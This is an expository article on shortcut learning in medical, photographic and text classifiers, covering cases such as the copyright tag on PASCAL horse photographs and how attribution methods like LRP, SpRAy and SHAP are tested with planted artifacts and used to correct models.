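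None of this rules out every other difference between the collections, such as how the images were cropped. Editing a single X-ray gives cleaner evidence, because the marker changes while the patient, diagnosis and scanner stay the same. It shows that the marker affects the prediction, but not how much of the overall drop it accounts for. Varying the correlation in the training data, as Zech and Bender and their colleagues did, comes closer to measuring that, since every training set can come from the same hospitals or machines and use the same labels.

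A good external score, meaning one on data from new hospitals, does not prove that a classifier uses no shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at new hospitals as well as old ones. If either is related to COVID-19 in both places, a classifier can use it and still score well externally. They therefore attribute only a minority of their classifiers' performance to the disease itself, less than the external scores alone would suggest.

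Signs of other diseases can also serve as shortcuts. When *RoentMod*, a tool that edits chest X-rays, added the signs of one disease to images that showed no disease, existing classifiers often gave higher scores for other diseases too, perhaps because the diseases tend to occur together. Signs of treatment can have the same effect. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, which doctors treat by inserting a tube into the chest. Many of the positive images in the NIH collection show the tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube and miss untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Testing on another hospital's archive might not reveal this, because doctors there insert chest tubes too.

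## The copyright tag on horse photographs

The best-known shortcut in photographs involved a classifier that recognised horses well on a standard test set. Nobody noticed a problem until researchers drew attribution maps of its predictions and found the highlights on a copyright tag in the corner of the picture. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes the case, which did much to make explanation methods popular for finding shortcuts. The researchers who studied pneumonia and COVID-19 classifiers, by contrast, had a possible shortcut in mind before they drew any maps, because they knew that their X-rays came from different hospitals.

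### A tag on one horse photograph in five

The photographs come from PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 images labelled with 20 kinds of object, which researchers used for years to compare classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, which is an older, non-neural design. The neural network was trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and then adapted to PASCAL. The Fisher vector classifier describes the edges in many small patches of an image, summarises these descriptions for each of eight areas (the whole image, three strips and four quarters), and passes the summaries to a linear classifier.

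The table shows the average precision of both classifiers on the test set. Average precision is 100% if a classifier ranks every photograph of the object above every photograph without it.

| Classifier | Horse | Boat | Aeroplane | Average of 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector | 80.5% | 70.9% | 79.1% | 60.0% |
| Neural network | 81.6% | 77.2% | 88.1% | 72.1% |

The Fisher vector classifier scored 12 points lower than the other classifier on average, but only about one point lower on horses. The small gap on horses wouldn't have revealed the shortcut by itself, since the two classifiers also scored about the same on chairs and sofas.

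In the attribution maps for horses, the neural network's highlights were on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's were mostly in the bottom left corner, on the tag of a horse-themed picture archive. People had used the benchmark for almost a decade without noticing such tags. When the researchers checked the dataset, they found them at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse photographs, in both the training and test sets.

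When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. The highlight in the corner of the map vanished, and the rest of the map stayed the same. The neural network's prediction barely changed. The researchers also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow, which the Fisher vector classifier correctly rejected as a horse. When they pasted the tag into the corner, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". The meadow was in both versions, so the tag caused the change, although a car on grass may already be closer to a horse photograph than a car in a street.

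A comparison over the whole test set supports the same conclusion. The Fisher vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones. The tag made little difference for the neural network, so the tagged photographs were probably not just easier to classify. The classifier's reliance on the tag is fairly well established, though a 2026 experiment with watermarked cats and dogs challenges the usual interpretation of the case.

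The tag cannot explain the whole 80.5%, because four in five horse photographs have no tag. Many of the untagged photographs show riding competitions, and in those the maps highlighted hurdles. For boats, the Fisher vector classifier relied on water in the lower part of the picture, and it labelled a photograph of a shipwreck on land "aeroplane". The boats often counted against the "boat" label, apparently because they covered some of the water.

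Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest two reasons why the Fisher vector classifier used the tag and the neural network did not. The Fisher vector design keeps separate numbers for each area of the image, which makes it easy to give weight to a pattern that always appears in the same corner. The neural network had already learned from ImageNet what horses and zebras look like, so it needed other cues less.

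### How Layer-wise Relevance Propagation divides up a score

The maps came from Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP). Unlike a gradient map, LRP takes the score itself and divides it among the pixels. It starts at the output and works backwards one layer at a time, and each unit passes its share of the score, called its relevance, to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, the relevance of unit $i$ is

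$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

Nothing is gained or lost on the way, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the score:

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x).$$

This is the conservation rule. Take a tiny network with two inputs, "tag" and "horse outline", both equal to 1. Hidden unit A computes 3 × tag + 1 × outline, which is 4. Hidden unit B computes 1 × tag + 1 × outline, which is 2. The output is A + 2 × B, so the score for "horse" is 8. LRP divides it up as follows:

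1. A contributed 4 to the output and B contributed 2 × 2 = 4, so each receives a relevance of 4.
2. Three-quarters of A's value came from the tag, so A passes 3 to the tag and 1 to the outline.
3. Half of B's value came from each input, so B passes 2 to the tag and 2 to the outline.
4. The tag ends up with 5 and the outline with 3, which add up to 8.

In this example, the tag's relevance equals the drop in the score, from 8 to 3, when the tag is set to zero. Real networks have units that switch on and off, so removing an input can change the score by more or less than its relevance.

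Conservation also leaves a good deal of freedom. Suppose a unit has the value 2 because one input contributed +3 and another −1. LRP has variants that treat positive and negative contributions separately, with a weight $\alpha$ on the positive ones and $\beta$ on the negative ones, where $\alpha + \beta = 1$. If the unit's relevance is 2, three of the available rules give these results:

| Rule | Input that contributed +3 | Input that contributed −1 | Sum |
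|---|---|---|---|
| Simple proportion | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three satisfy the conservation rule, but under the last, the opposing input disappears from the map. Lapuschkin and colleagues used $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = -1$ for the neural network on photographs and $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ for networks that played Atari games. For the Atari networks, they used a different rule at the pixels, because the black background would otherwise have received no relevance. For the Fisher vector classifier, they spread the relevance of each patch description evenly over the patch, so its maps are coarse.

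One of the games, Breakout, shows how LRP and gradient maps can differ. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, and a good strategy is to dig a tunnel at the side so the ball can bounce around behind the wall. As a network learned this strategy, LRP assigned more and more relevance to the tunnel. Gradient maps assigned it none, and they highlighted the area around the ball rather than the ball itself. Lapuschkin and colleagues count this in LRP's favour, and they explain the halo around the ball by the fact that the gradient shows where the ball would have to be to change the output most. But they judged the maps against the strategy that people could see in the play, and a map can match that strategy without showing what the network computed.

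### From single maps to clusters

A person can look through a few dozen maps, but a shortcut that appears in one image out of a hundred may not be among them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps of a whole class into groups so that a person has to look at only a few examples of each. It has these steps:

1. Compute an LRP map for every image in the class.
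2. Shrink every map to the same small size. They used a grid of 20 by 20 cells and got similar results with grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50.
3. Link each map to the few maps most similar to it, about $\log n$ of them for a class of $n$ images. This gives a network of links in which similar maps are close together.
4. Use the mathematics of that network to estimate how many separate clusters it contains.
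5. Show the clusters to a person, who works out what the maps in each have in common.

Step 4 uses a matrix called the graph Laplacian, $L = D - W$. The entry $w_{ij}$ of $W$ is the strength of the link between maps $i$ and $j$, and $D$ lists the total strength of each map's links on its diagonal. The number of eigenvalues of $L$ that equal zero is the number of completely separate clusters. With four maps linked only in two pairs, for instance, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2. If a weak link of strength 0.1 joins the pairs, they become 0, 0.095, 2 and 2.105. There is strictly only one cluster now, but the jump after the second value still indicates two groups. This jump is the *eigengap*, and a large one after several small eigenvalues suggests that the classifier treats different images of the same object in distinct ways. (In practice the researchers used a rescaled version of $L$, which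 allows comparisons between classes of different sizes.)

Horses ranked as the most suspicious of the 20 classes for the Fisher vector classifier. Its maps of the horse photographs formed four clusters: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, a tag in an upright photograph, and a tag in a wide photograph. The neural network's maps of the same photographs formed a single cluster. The photographs themselves also formed a single cluster, so clustering them without a classifier would not have revealed the tag.

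The researchers already knew about the tag from looking at maps by hand, so the horses were a check on SpRAy. In the aeroplane class, SpRAy exposed a shortcut they hadn't known about. A small cluster of the neural network's maps highlighted the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network needed square images, so the researchers had padded the rectangular photographs by repeating the pixels at the border. A photograph of an aeroplane in flight usually has sky at its edges, so the padding produced smooth blue bands, which the network had learned to associate with aeroplanes.

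They confirmed this by filling the borders in other ways. Of these alternatives, random noise lowered the aeroplane score most and sky-blue filling lowered it least. When they added plain bands to photographs without aeroplanes, the aeroplane score tended to rise, more so with bands at the top and bottom than at the sides. The artifact was not in the PASCAL photographs, so checking the original files would not have revealed it.

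The researchers had previously inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the bands. For each class, they had also calculated the ratio of average relevance outside the box around the object to average relevance inside it. The neural network's ratio for aeroplanes was low, which suggested that it relied on the aeroplanes themselves. It mostly did, but the bands mattered in a minority of pictures, and averaging hid this.

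SpRAy can also miss shortcuts. It compares maps cell by cell, which is why the tag produced separate clusters for upright and wide photographs. A tag that could be anywhere in the picture would probably not form a tidy cluster, and a scanner's effect on contrast has no location. The method also cannot distinguish shortcuts from valid features. The horses and riders form a cluster just as the tags do, and a person has to recognise which cluster is the shortcut.

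Alexander Binder, who co-wrote the study, also described explanations as a tool for "iterative dataset design" in the Singapore University of Technology and Design's announcement *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?* In this process, developers find artefacts, remove them and retrain the model. This depends on first establishing that the highlighted feature is an artefact and that the model relies on it.

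### Later discoveries and how well interventions support them

Since then, researchers have credited explanation methods with finding shortcuts in several other fields, but have not always followed up with edits as direct as removing the tag. In *Pfungst and Clever Hans*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) report unintended cues in a widely used collection of brain scans, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative. They selected 990 MRI scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. In the LRP maps of networks trained on these scans, most of the relevance was at the boundary of the brain tissue, and little was in the contrast between grey and white matter, which the disease also affects.

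Developers often run software on such scans that removes everything but the brain, which is called skull-stripping. Tinauer and colleagues suspected that this step introduced a cue. They trained networks on scans with and without skull-stripping, and also on versions reduced to pure black and white, which keep shapes but lose shades of grey. The threshold between black and white is a percentage of the typical brightness of white matter. Each figure is the average accuracy over up to 30 training runs.

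| Version of the scan | Whole head | Skull-stripped |
|---|---|---|
| Shades of grey | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 13.75% | 62.5% | 78.1% |
| Black and white, threshold 27.5% | 72.7% | 79.6% |
| Black and white, threshold 41.25% | 78.0% | 81.6% |

On skull-stripped scans, removing the shades of grey made almost no difference at the highest threshold. This supports the idea, suggested by the maps, that shape is enough and texture adds little. It is weaker evidence than removing the tag from a horse photograph, because the researchers trained new networks instead of altering the input to an existing one. A network trained on black-and-white scans has to use shape, even though one trained on ordinary scans might still rely on texture. The maps don't establish that the two kinds of network use the same features either, since their strongest 10% of relevance overlapped by only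 15 to 17%.

It is also doubtful how much of this counts as a shortcut. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors measure the shrinkage to help diagnose it. The outline of a skull-stripped brain depends on both that shrinkage and where the software cut, so highlights at the boundary could reflect either. Skull-stripping raised accuracy by 10 points, but it may have done so by adding a cue or just by removing distracting material. The networks reached 78.0% accuracy with whole-head scans in black and white, so much of the accuracy doesn't depend on skull-stripping. The experiment confirms that the networks can do without texture, but it doesn't show that they rely on an artefact of the software.

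A study of metals by Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University provides a cleaner contrast. It appeared in *Communications Materials* on October 19, 2026, according to Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates*. The researchers trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal structures in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction images. X-rays scattered by a crystal reinforce one another in certain directions, and these Bragg reflections reveal the crystal's structure. The researchers trained both networks first on ImageNet photographs and last on only 250 real diffraction images. One network was also trained on simulated diffraction images in between.

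The two networks were about equally accurate in conventional tests. The maps indicated that the network without the simulations used background texture and pixel noise, while the other used the Bragg reflections. Robustness tests also revealed a difference between the networks, but Radar Digital does not describe what these tests changed in the images, so it is unclear how directly they confirm the maps. The result qualifies the explanation for the horses, where training on ImageNet seemed to protect the network. That training may help a network recognise horses because it includes similar animals, such as zebras, but it evidently doesn't teach a network what crystals look like.

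Models trained without labels can also have this problem. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists anomaly detection among the tasks in which researchers have found Clever Hans behaviour. An anomaly detector learns what normal examples look like and flags whatever differs from them, so it may flag an example because of an irrelevant difference in how it was recorded.

### Group labels from SpRAy

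Once developers know that a model uses a shortcut, they may want to correct it, and many correction methods need a group label for every image. Adding these by hand is slow. If SpRAy puts the tagged horses in clusters of their own, a person could label each cluster at once instead. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested how well this works when data are scarce and the shortcut is very strong. They used five datasets, each with two classes:

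| Dataset | What the model should learn | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares (artificial) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Whether a person is smiling | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Whether a person is blond | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast from the hospital |
| Follicles | Maturity of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

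The study used Follicles, a small medical dataset, without changing it. Most immature follicles in it are small and most maturing ones are large, so size alone gives the right answer for 82% of its 1,507 images. From each of the other datasets, the study drew 800 images for training and 200 for validation, the data that developers use to choose between versions of a model. In one arrangement, the shortcut agreed with the label for 98% of the images in each class. Each class then had 392 training images that followed the pattern and 8 that broke it. Only 2 validation images per class broke it.

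A model that used only the shortcut would score 98% on the validation set and 50% on a test set with four equal groups. Someone with group labels could instead choose the model with the best average accuracy over the four groups, but a single mistake in a group of 2 images moves this average by 12.5 percentage points, while one in a group of 98 moves it by about a quarter of a point. The choice therefore depends heavily on how each model happens to do on four photographs. Delzer and Bender conclude that the shortage of such images makes choosing a model unreliable, whichever correction method one uses.

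SpRAy had trouble with complex shortcuts and severe imbalance. One complex shortcut is gender in CelebA Blond, which a network has to infer from hair, eyebrows, make-up, the chin and the presence of a beard. The maps for different people highlight different mixtures of these features, and they don't form clear clusters as the maps of a tag in a fixed corner do. Some of the original CelebA labels are also wrong. Delzer and Bender used a variant of LRP that can follow relevance through selected channels inside the network. This helps when two features overlap in the picture, but it did not remove the problem.

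Imbalance makes even small errors harmful. If SpRAy wrongly put just 2% of the 392 ordinary images of a class into the group that breaks the pattern, 8 images would join the 8 that belong there, and half of the group would be wrong. If a correction method then gave this group extra weight, the 8 misplaced images would strengthen the shortcut while the other 8 weakened it. Yet Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy except labelling by hand.

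### Five ways to correct a model

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods, each starting from the same network that had learned the shortcut. Two of them don't use explanations. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) assumes that the network has learned both the intended feature and the shortcut but gives the shortcut too much weight. It retrains only the last layer, on a set with equal numbers of examples from all four groups. Group Distributionally Robust Optimization (Group DRO) keeps training the network but gives more weight to whichever group has had the largest errors.

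The other three methods grew out of explanation research. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Finding and removing Clever Hans*, introduced the family to which two of them belong, Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC). Its methods first find a direction $v$ in the network's internal activations that corresponds to the shortcut, much as TCAV does for a concept. Projective ClArC then replaces each image's value along that direction with a typical value for images without the shortcut. If $a$ is the list of activations for an image, $z$ is the average for images without the shortcut and $v$ has length 1, the corrected activations are

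$$a' = (I - vv^{\top})\,a + vv^{\top}z.$$

For example, with $a = (5, 2)$, $z = (1, 3)$ and the shortcut along the first coordinate, the result is $(1, 2)$. The method changes the activations for every image, including those without the shortcut, so if the intended feature lies partly along the same direction, the network loses part of that feature too. Right Reason ClArC instead trains the network further, with a penalty on how much its output changes when the activations move along $v$.

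The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), turns counterfactual images into new training data. A teacher, ideally a human expert, judges whether the class has really changed in each image. Suppose the network switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the generator has made the watermark bolder. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, and the image goes into the training set with the label "not smiling". Repeating this fills the groups that were nearly empty. CFKD needs no group labels, and it can work even if no original image breaks the pattern.

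Delzer and Bender ran the other four methods twice, once with the true group labels and once with labels from SpRAy. They found that the explanation-based methods generally did better than DFR and Group DRO, and that CFKD improved results most consistently.

The small groups probably account for much of this. DFR needs equal groups, so if the smallest group in the training set has 8 images, it can use only 32 of the 800 images. Group DRO can weight those 8 images heavily, but a network can memorise them and still use the shortcut for the rest. Earlier evaluations of both methods typically had hundreds of images in the smallest groups. CFKD addresses the shortage by producing more of the scarce images. The ClArC methods find the shortcut's direction by comparing images with and without it within one class. In the study's other arrangement, one class had 200 training images of each kind, so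 the direction didn't have to depend on the group of 8.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. Developers normally use Group DRO from the start of training, but here it had to repair a network that had already learned the shortcut. CFKD needs no group labels, but it needs a teacher who can judge every altered image correctly, which gives it a lot of information that the other methods don't get. Sidney Bender also led the development of CFKD. The results are good evidence that explanations can help correct a known shortcut when few images break the pattern. They are much weaker evidence that explanations can help find an unknown one, since Delzer and Bender had chosen the shortcuts and knew what the clusters should look like.

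### Discoveries and misses

People often cite the horse tag together with the wolves in the snow, but Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built the wolf classifier to rely on snow. LIME's explanations helped more of their students notice this. Because the experimenters knew the answer beforehand, LIME could have failed the test. However, the experiment covered only one shortcut, which suited the method.

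Nobody planted the horse tag, so it is better evidence than a planted shortcut would be that explanation methods can find shortcuts people have overlooked in data they know well. But it doesn't show how often the methods succeed. Researchers write up the maps that reveal something odd, but when a map misses a shortcut, they usually have nothing to report. The published discoveries could therefore be most of the shortcuts that researchers could have found, or a tiny fraction of them.

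In one example from PASCAL VOC, researchers who inspected maps by hand found the tag but not the bands of sky, and they learned of the miss only because SpRAy later found the bands. If the same classifiers relied on something that both approaches missed, it would still be unknown. Planting shortcuts in a dataset lets researchers count how many a method misses.

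## Bird photographs with randomised labels

A network may learn other features even when a planted shortcut is enough to identify a class. Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted a dog onto every photograph of a bamboo forest and onto no other kind of scene, so the dog was enough to identify the forest. Their network recognised 97% of the forests with the dog and 78% without it. It had evidently learned something about bamboo too, so nobody knew how much importance a correct attribution map should assign to each.

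In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) solved this problem by making everything but their own edits useless for predicting the label. They randomly relabelled photographs of birds, then edited each one according to its new label, so a network could score well only by using the edit. The team included Marco Tulio Ribeiro, who had introduced LIME, one of the methods they tested.

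### Labels that the birds cannot predict

In its simplest form, the procedure has four steps:

1. Take photographs of two species of bird and discard the original labels.
2. Toss a coin for each photograph to give it the new label A or B.
3. Add an artifact that depends on the new label, such as a watermark on every A and nothing on the Bs.
4. Train a network to predict the new labels, and test it on other photographs treated in the same way.

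The coin doesn't have to be fair. If $p_i$ is the share of photographs that show species $i$, and $r_{ij}$ is the probability that a photograph of species $i$ gets the new label $j$, then a model that ignores the artifact can expect an accuracy of at most

$$\sum_i p_i \max_j r_{ij}.$$

Even someone who identifies every bird correctly can do no better than guess the most common new label for each species. If 60% of the first species become A and 60% of the second become B, their accuracy can be at most 60%. If a fair coin assigns the labels, the limit is 50%.

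A model that clearly beats the bound must be using the artifact. If the coin is fair, and a model gets its answer from the artifact in a share $q$ of the photographs and guesses in the rest, its accuracy is at most $q + (1-q)/2$. A model with 95% accuracy must therefore be using the artifact in at least 90% of the photographs.

### Effective regions and the attribution percentage

The *effective region* of an artifact is the set of pixels that it changes. The *joint effective region* combines the regions for all the labels, so it includes places where a picture with a different label would have been edited. The *attribution percentage* of a region $F$ is its share of the total attribution in the map:

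$$\text{Attr\%}(F) = \frac{\sum_{i \in F} |s_i|}{\sum_i |s_i|},$$

where $s_i$ is the score of pixel $i$. For example, suppose that a picture has 100 pixels, that label A adds a watermark to 10 of them at the bottom, and that label B adds a date stamp to 5 of them at the top. A map for a picture labelled A might look like this:

| Part of the picture | Pixels | Total attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 10 | 12 |
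| Place where a date stamp would be | 5 | 3 |
| Everything else | 85 | 5 |

The effective region is the watermark, and its attribution percentage is 12/20, or 60%. The joint effective region has 15 pixels and an attribution percentage of 75%. The baselines are 10% and 15%, which are the percentages these regions would get if the map scored every pixel equally.

The joint region matters because a model can legitimately use the absence of an artifact. In this example, a missing date stamp indicates label A as well as the watermark does. If label A adds a watermark and label B adds nothing, the effective region of a B picture is empty, so every map would score 0% on it. The network can recognise a B picture only by checking where the watermark would be, and the joint region includes that place.

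### Results for the photographs

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,200 photographs per class and used ResNet-34, a standard image network with 34 layers. They planted five kinds of artifact, including a blurred region, a change in brightness and a watermark. They trained 100 models, 70% of which exceeded 95% accuracy. They then drew maps with five methods: the input gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP.

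A map that credited only what the network needed would have an attribution percentage close to 100%. No method came near that consistently. SHAP did best, giving an average of 69% of its attribution to the effective region when that region covered 40% of the image, so a pixel inside the region received about 3.3 times as much attribution as one outside it. According to MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, most of the other methods barely reached a random baseline of 50%, and some fell below it in some cases.

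The researchers wanted artifacts so obvious that a network would be certain to learn them, but the maps still gave much of their attribution to other parts of the picture. Inspectors might notice an obvious artifact just by looking through the photographs, so they need more help with ones that are hard to see. Serena Booth, who co-wrote the study, told MIT News that a network could use differences that people can't perceive, such as the resolution of an image.

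If a method's final score is close to chance, its attribution can shift little towards the artifact during training, even as accuracy rises from 50% to over 95%. Other methods may respond too early. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) describes networks trained to tell horses from zebras, with a watermark on different proportions of the images. The researchers ranked 12 segments of the picture by their LRP attribution. With a watermark on 25% of the images, it already had an average rank of about 2.3, although its presence changed accuracy by only 3.6 percentage points. With more watermarked images, the rank improved only to about 1.5, while the effect on accuracy grew to 50 points. A high rank was therefore a good early warning, but a poor measure of how much the network depended on the watermark.

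### Why a missing watermark is hard to show

All the methods Zhou and colleagues tested were better at highlighting an artifact than at showing that a prediction depended on its absence. This is partly due to how the methods are defined. Suppose a network's score for "no watermark" is 1 when there is no watermark and −1 when there is one. Integrated Gradients attributions add up to the difference between the picture's score and the baseline's. If neither has a watermark, the attributions add up to zero, even though the network's answer depends only on the watermark's absence.

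Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, demonstrated the problem with a network small enough to check by reading its weights. The network had to tell whether a picture contained a green pixel. The other coloured pixels were red or blue, and their number carried no information about the answer. Red and blue pixels raised the network's score for "no green pixel", and green pixels lowered it. For pictures without green, Integrated Gradients highlighted the red and blue pixels, which had raised the score, but a person looking at the map would not have learned that green mattered.

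The researchers addressed this by computing attributions for the same score on pictures from the other class. A green pixel lowers the "no green pixel" score, so it appears on the map with a negative attribution. Someone checking whether a model relies on the absence of a watermark could likewise map the score for the unmarked class on marked pictures. They would need more maps and a method that keeps the sign of each attribution, since the usual gradient maps show only the size.

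An auditor who looks only at the marked class can miss half of the problem. Hesse and colleagues showed this with photographs of skin lesions, in which every benign training example had a coloured patch and no malignant one did. A common correction is to penalise the network during training for any attribution on the patch. They compared penalising attribution for the "benign" score alone with penalising it for both scores. The table shows accuracy on validation images.

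| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, patch added |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on "benign" score | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on both scores | 74% | 88% | 43% |

Penalising only the "benign" score helped, but the network still used the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. Penalising both scores raised the average accuracy on images without patches to 81%, the same as for a network trained on data without the shortcut. But adding a patch reduced accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43%, so the network probably still relied on patches to some extent, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that penalising both scores removed the bias.

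### Attention and rationales in text

Zhou and colleagues ran similar tests on text, set up so that only a small set of words carried information about the label. They first tested *attention*, a part of many language networks that gives each word a weight and takes a weighted average of the network's internal representations of the words. Researchers often read the weights as an explanation, since a word with a large weight contributes more to the average.

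The informative words made up 7.9% of the text and received 8.6% of the attention, so on average each got only about 10% more attention than an uninformative word. Someone looking for the words with the most attention would have had little chance of identifying the informative ones.

However, the network may still have used the informative words. In many language networks, each word's representation already contains information from the surrounding words by the time attention combines the representations. The network can then get information from an informative word by attending to its neighbour. The attention weights correctly show which representations the network combined, but not where the information in them came from.

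*Rationale models* are designed to avoid this problem. One part of the model selects some of the words, and another part makes a prediction from those words alone. These models did better in the tests, but their selections still did not match the informative words perfectly. Some mismatch is to be expected, because when several words give away the same label, the model only needs to select one of them. A more serious possibility is that the two parts develop a code. The first part reads the whole text, so it could select a comma for one label and a full stop for the other. The second part would then predict correctly from punctuation that tells a reader nothing about the label.

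### Earlier tests with a doubtful answer key

Researchers had planted shortcuts to test explanation methods before, but Zhou and colleagues argue that the assumed ground truth in some of these tests was wrong. One test they criticise comes from *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020). Adebayo and colleagues put birds on sky backgrounds and dogs on bamboo backgrounds, trained a network on these pictures, and tested it on backgrounds without animals. The network got 97% right, which they took as confirmation that it had learned the spurious association.

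That score shows that the background was enough for the network to answer correctly, but not that the network ignored the animals. The same kind of network told birds from dogs with 94% accuracy when trained on photographs without the planted backgrounds, so the animals were also useful. A test with birds on bamboo and dogs on sky would have shown which cue the network relied on when the two conflicted.

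The distinction affects the results because Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background. On a scale where 1 means identical, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. They also used a second ideal map, which weighted the first by the attribution for the same background without an animal. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, scored 0.075 on the first comparison and 0.98 on the second, the best score of all. One can't say which score to believe without knowing how much the network relied on the animal and how much on the background.

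Yang and Kim make a more modest claim for their benchmark, which Zhou and colleagues also criticise. Its main comparison used pictures that each combined one of ten objects with one of ten scenes. One network learned to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects reduced the first network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about the level of guessing, but raised the second's from 94.0% to 95.5%. This is good evidence that objects mattered more to the first network, so a sound explanation method should give them more attribution there. But it doesn't show how much attribution they should get in absolute terms, which random labels come closer to showing.

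### Does the bird test resemble a real audit?

The random labels that give the test its guarantee also make it unrealistic. In a real X-ray dataset, both signs of disease and the hospital tag predict the diagnosis, and a network usually learns some of each. In the bird photographs, only the artifact predicted the label. This should make the task easier for an explanation method, since there was nothing else to highlight, but a method's performance on such an unusual network might not predict its performance on an ordinary one.

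In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert and colleagues planted shortcuts in text while keeping most of the real labels. They used two sets of film reviews and one set of Wikipedia comments, some of them abusive. To each they added 20% more examples, which contained invented words that determined the label. In the simplest version the label depended on a single word, and in others it depended on a combination of two words or on the order of two words.

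Networks trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% right on a test set in which every text contained the shortcut, while networks trained on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on the original task fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so the networks trained on the mixed data had learned both the task and the shortcut. The researchers then measured the proportion of shortcut words that appeared at the top of each method's ranking.

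The results depended heavily on the network. For BERT, a widely used language model, ranking words by the size of their gradient found at least 99% of the shortcut words in seven of nine tests and 87% in the worst. For an older recurrent network, the same method found only about half of them in six of the nine tests. Multiplying the gradient by the input worked perfectly for the recurrent network when the shortcut was one word, but found only 35% when the shortcut was a combination of two words in long film reviews. These results show that explanation methods can find a planted shortcut in a network that has also learned the real task, but that a good result for one network or shortcut may not carry over to another.

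*Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks, including several vision transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks such as ResNet-34. The methods' rankings on convolutional networks did not reliably carry over to transformers. SHAP's first place among the five methods tested on ResNet-34 is therefore a weak reason to choose it for a different network.

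In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) object more generally to tests that plant features and then train a network on them, because the network may learn only some of the features. In their example, the label depended on objects in the centre and at the edge of the picture, but a network reached 100% accuracy using only those at the edge. They therefore set a network's weights by hand, so that they knew exactly which pixels it used. This problem affects the attribution percentage less than it affects measures that require every planted pixel to be highlighted. If a network recognises a watermark by a single letter, a map that highlights only that letter still has an attribution percentage of 100%.

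A stronger objection is that pixels outside the region may help the network detect the artifact, even though the random labels ensure that those pixels don't predict the label by themselves. For instance, comparing the middle of a photograph with its edges helps to show whether someone has brightened the middle. The edges are then a suppressor, and a correct map might assign them some importance. A score somewhat below 100% would be reasonable for this kind of artifact. It is harder to justify for a watermark with a fixed design, and a score no better than chance is a failure for either artifact.

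High scores may also overstate how well the explanation methods perform. *Feature salience* (2026) found that watermarks attract high attribution even when they carry no information about the label, and the tests on bird photographs did not control for this.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, measure what the network relies on instead of deducing it from accuracy. They use artificial data made of separate parts, like drawings of birds with removable wings and beaks, and define a part's importance as the change in the output when they remove it. Because the data are artificial, removing a part leaves no hole that might confuse the network. They test nine common explanation methods on black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations. This suggests that random labels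 were not the only reason for the poor results on the bird photographs, although drawings of birds are even less like hospital data than edited photographs are.

### What an inspector sees

The attribution percentage can also be low when a map would be useful. Suppose a watermark covers 2% of a picture and each of its pixels has ten times the score of any other pixel. An inspector would see the watermark at once, but its attribution percentage would be only about 17%, because the low scores across the other 98% of the picture add up.

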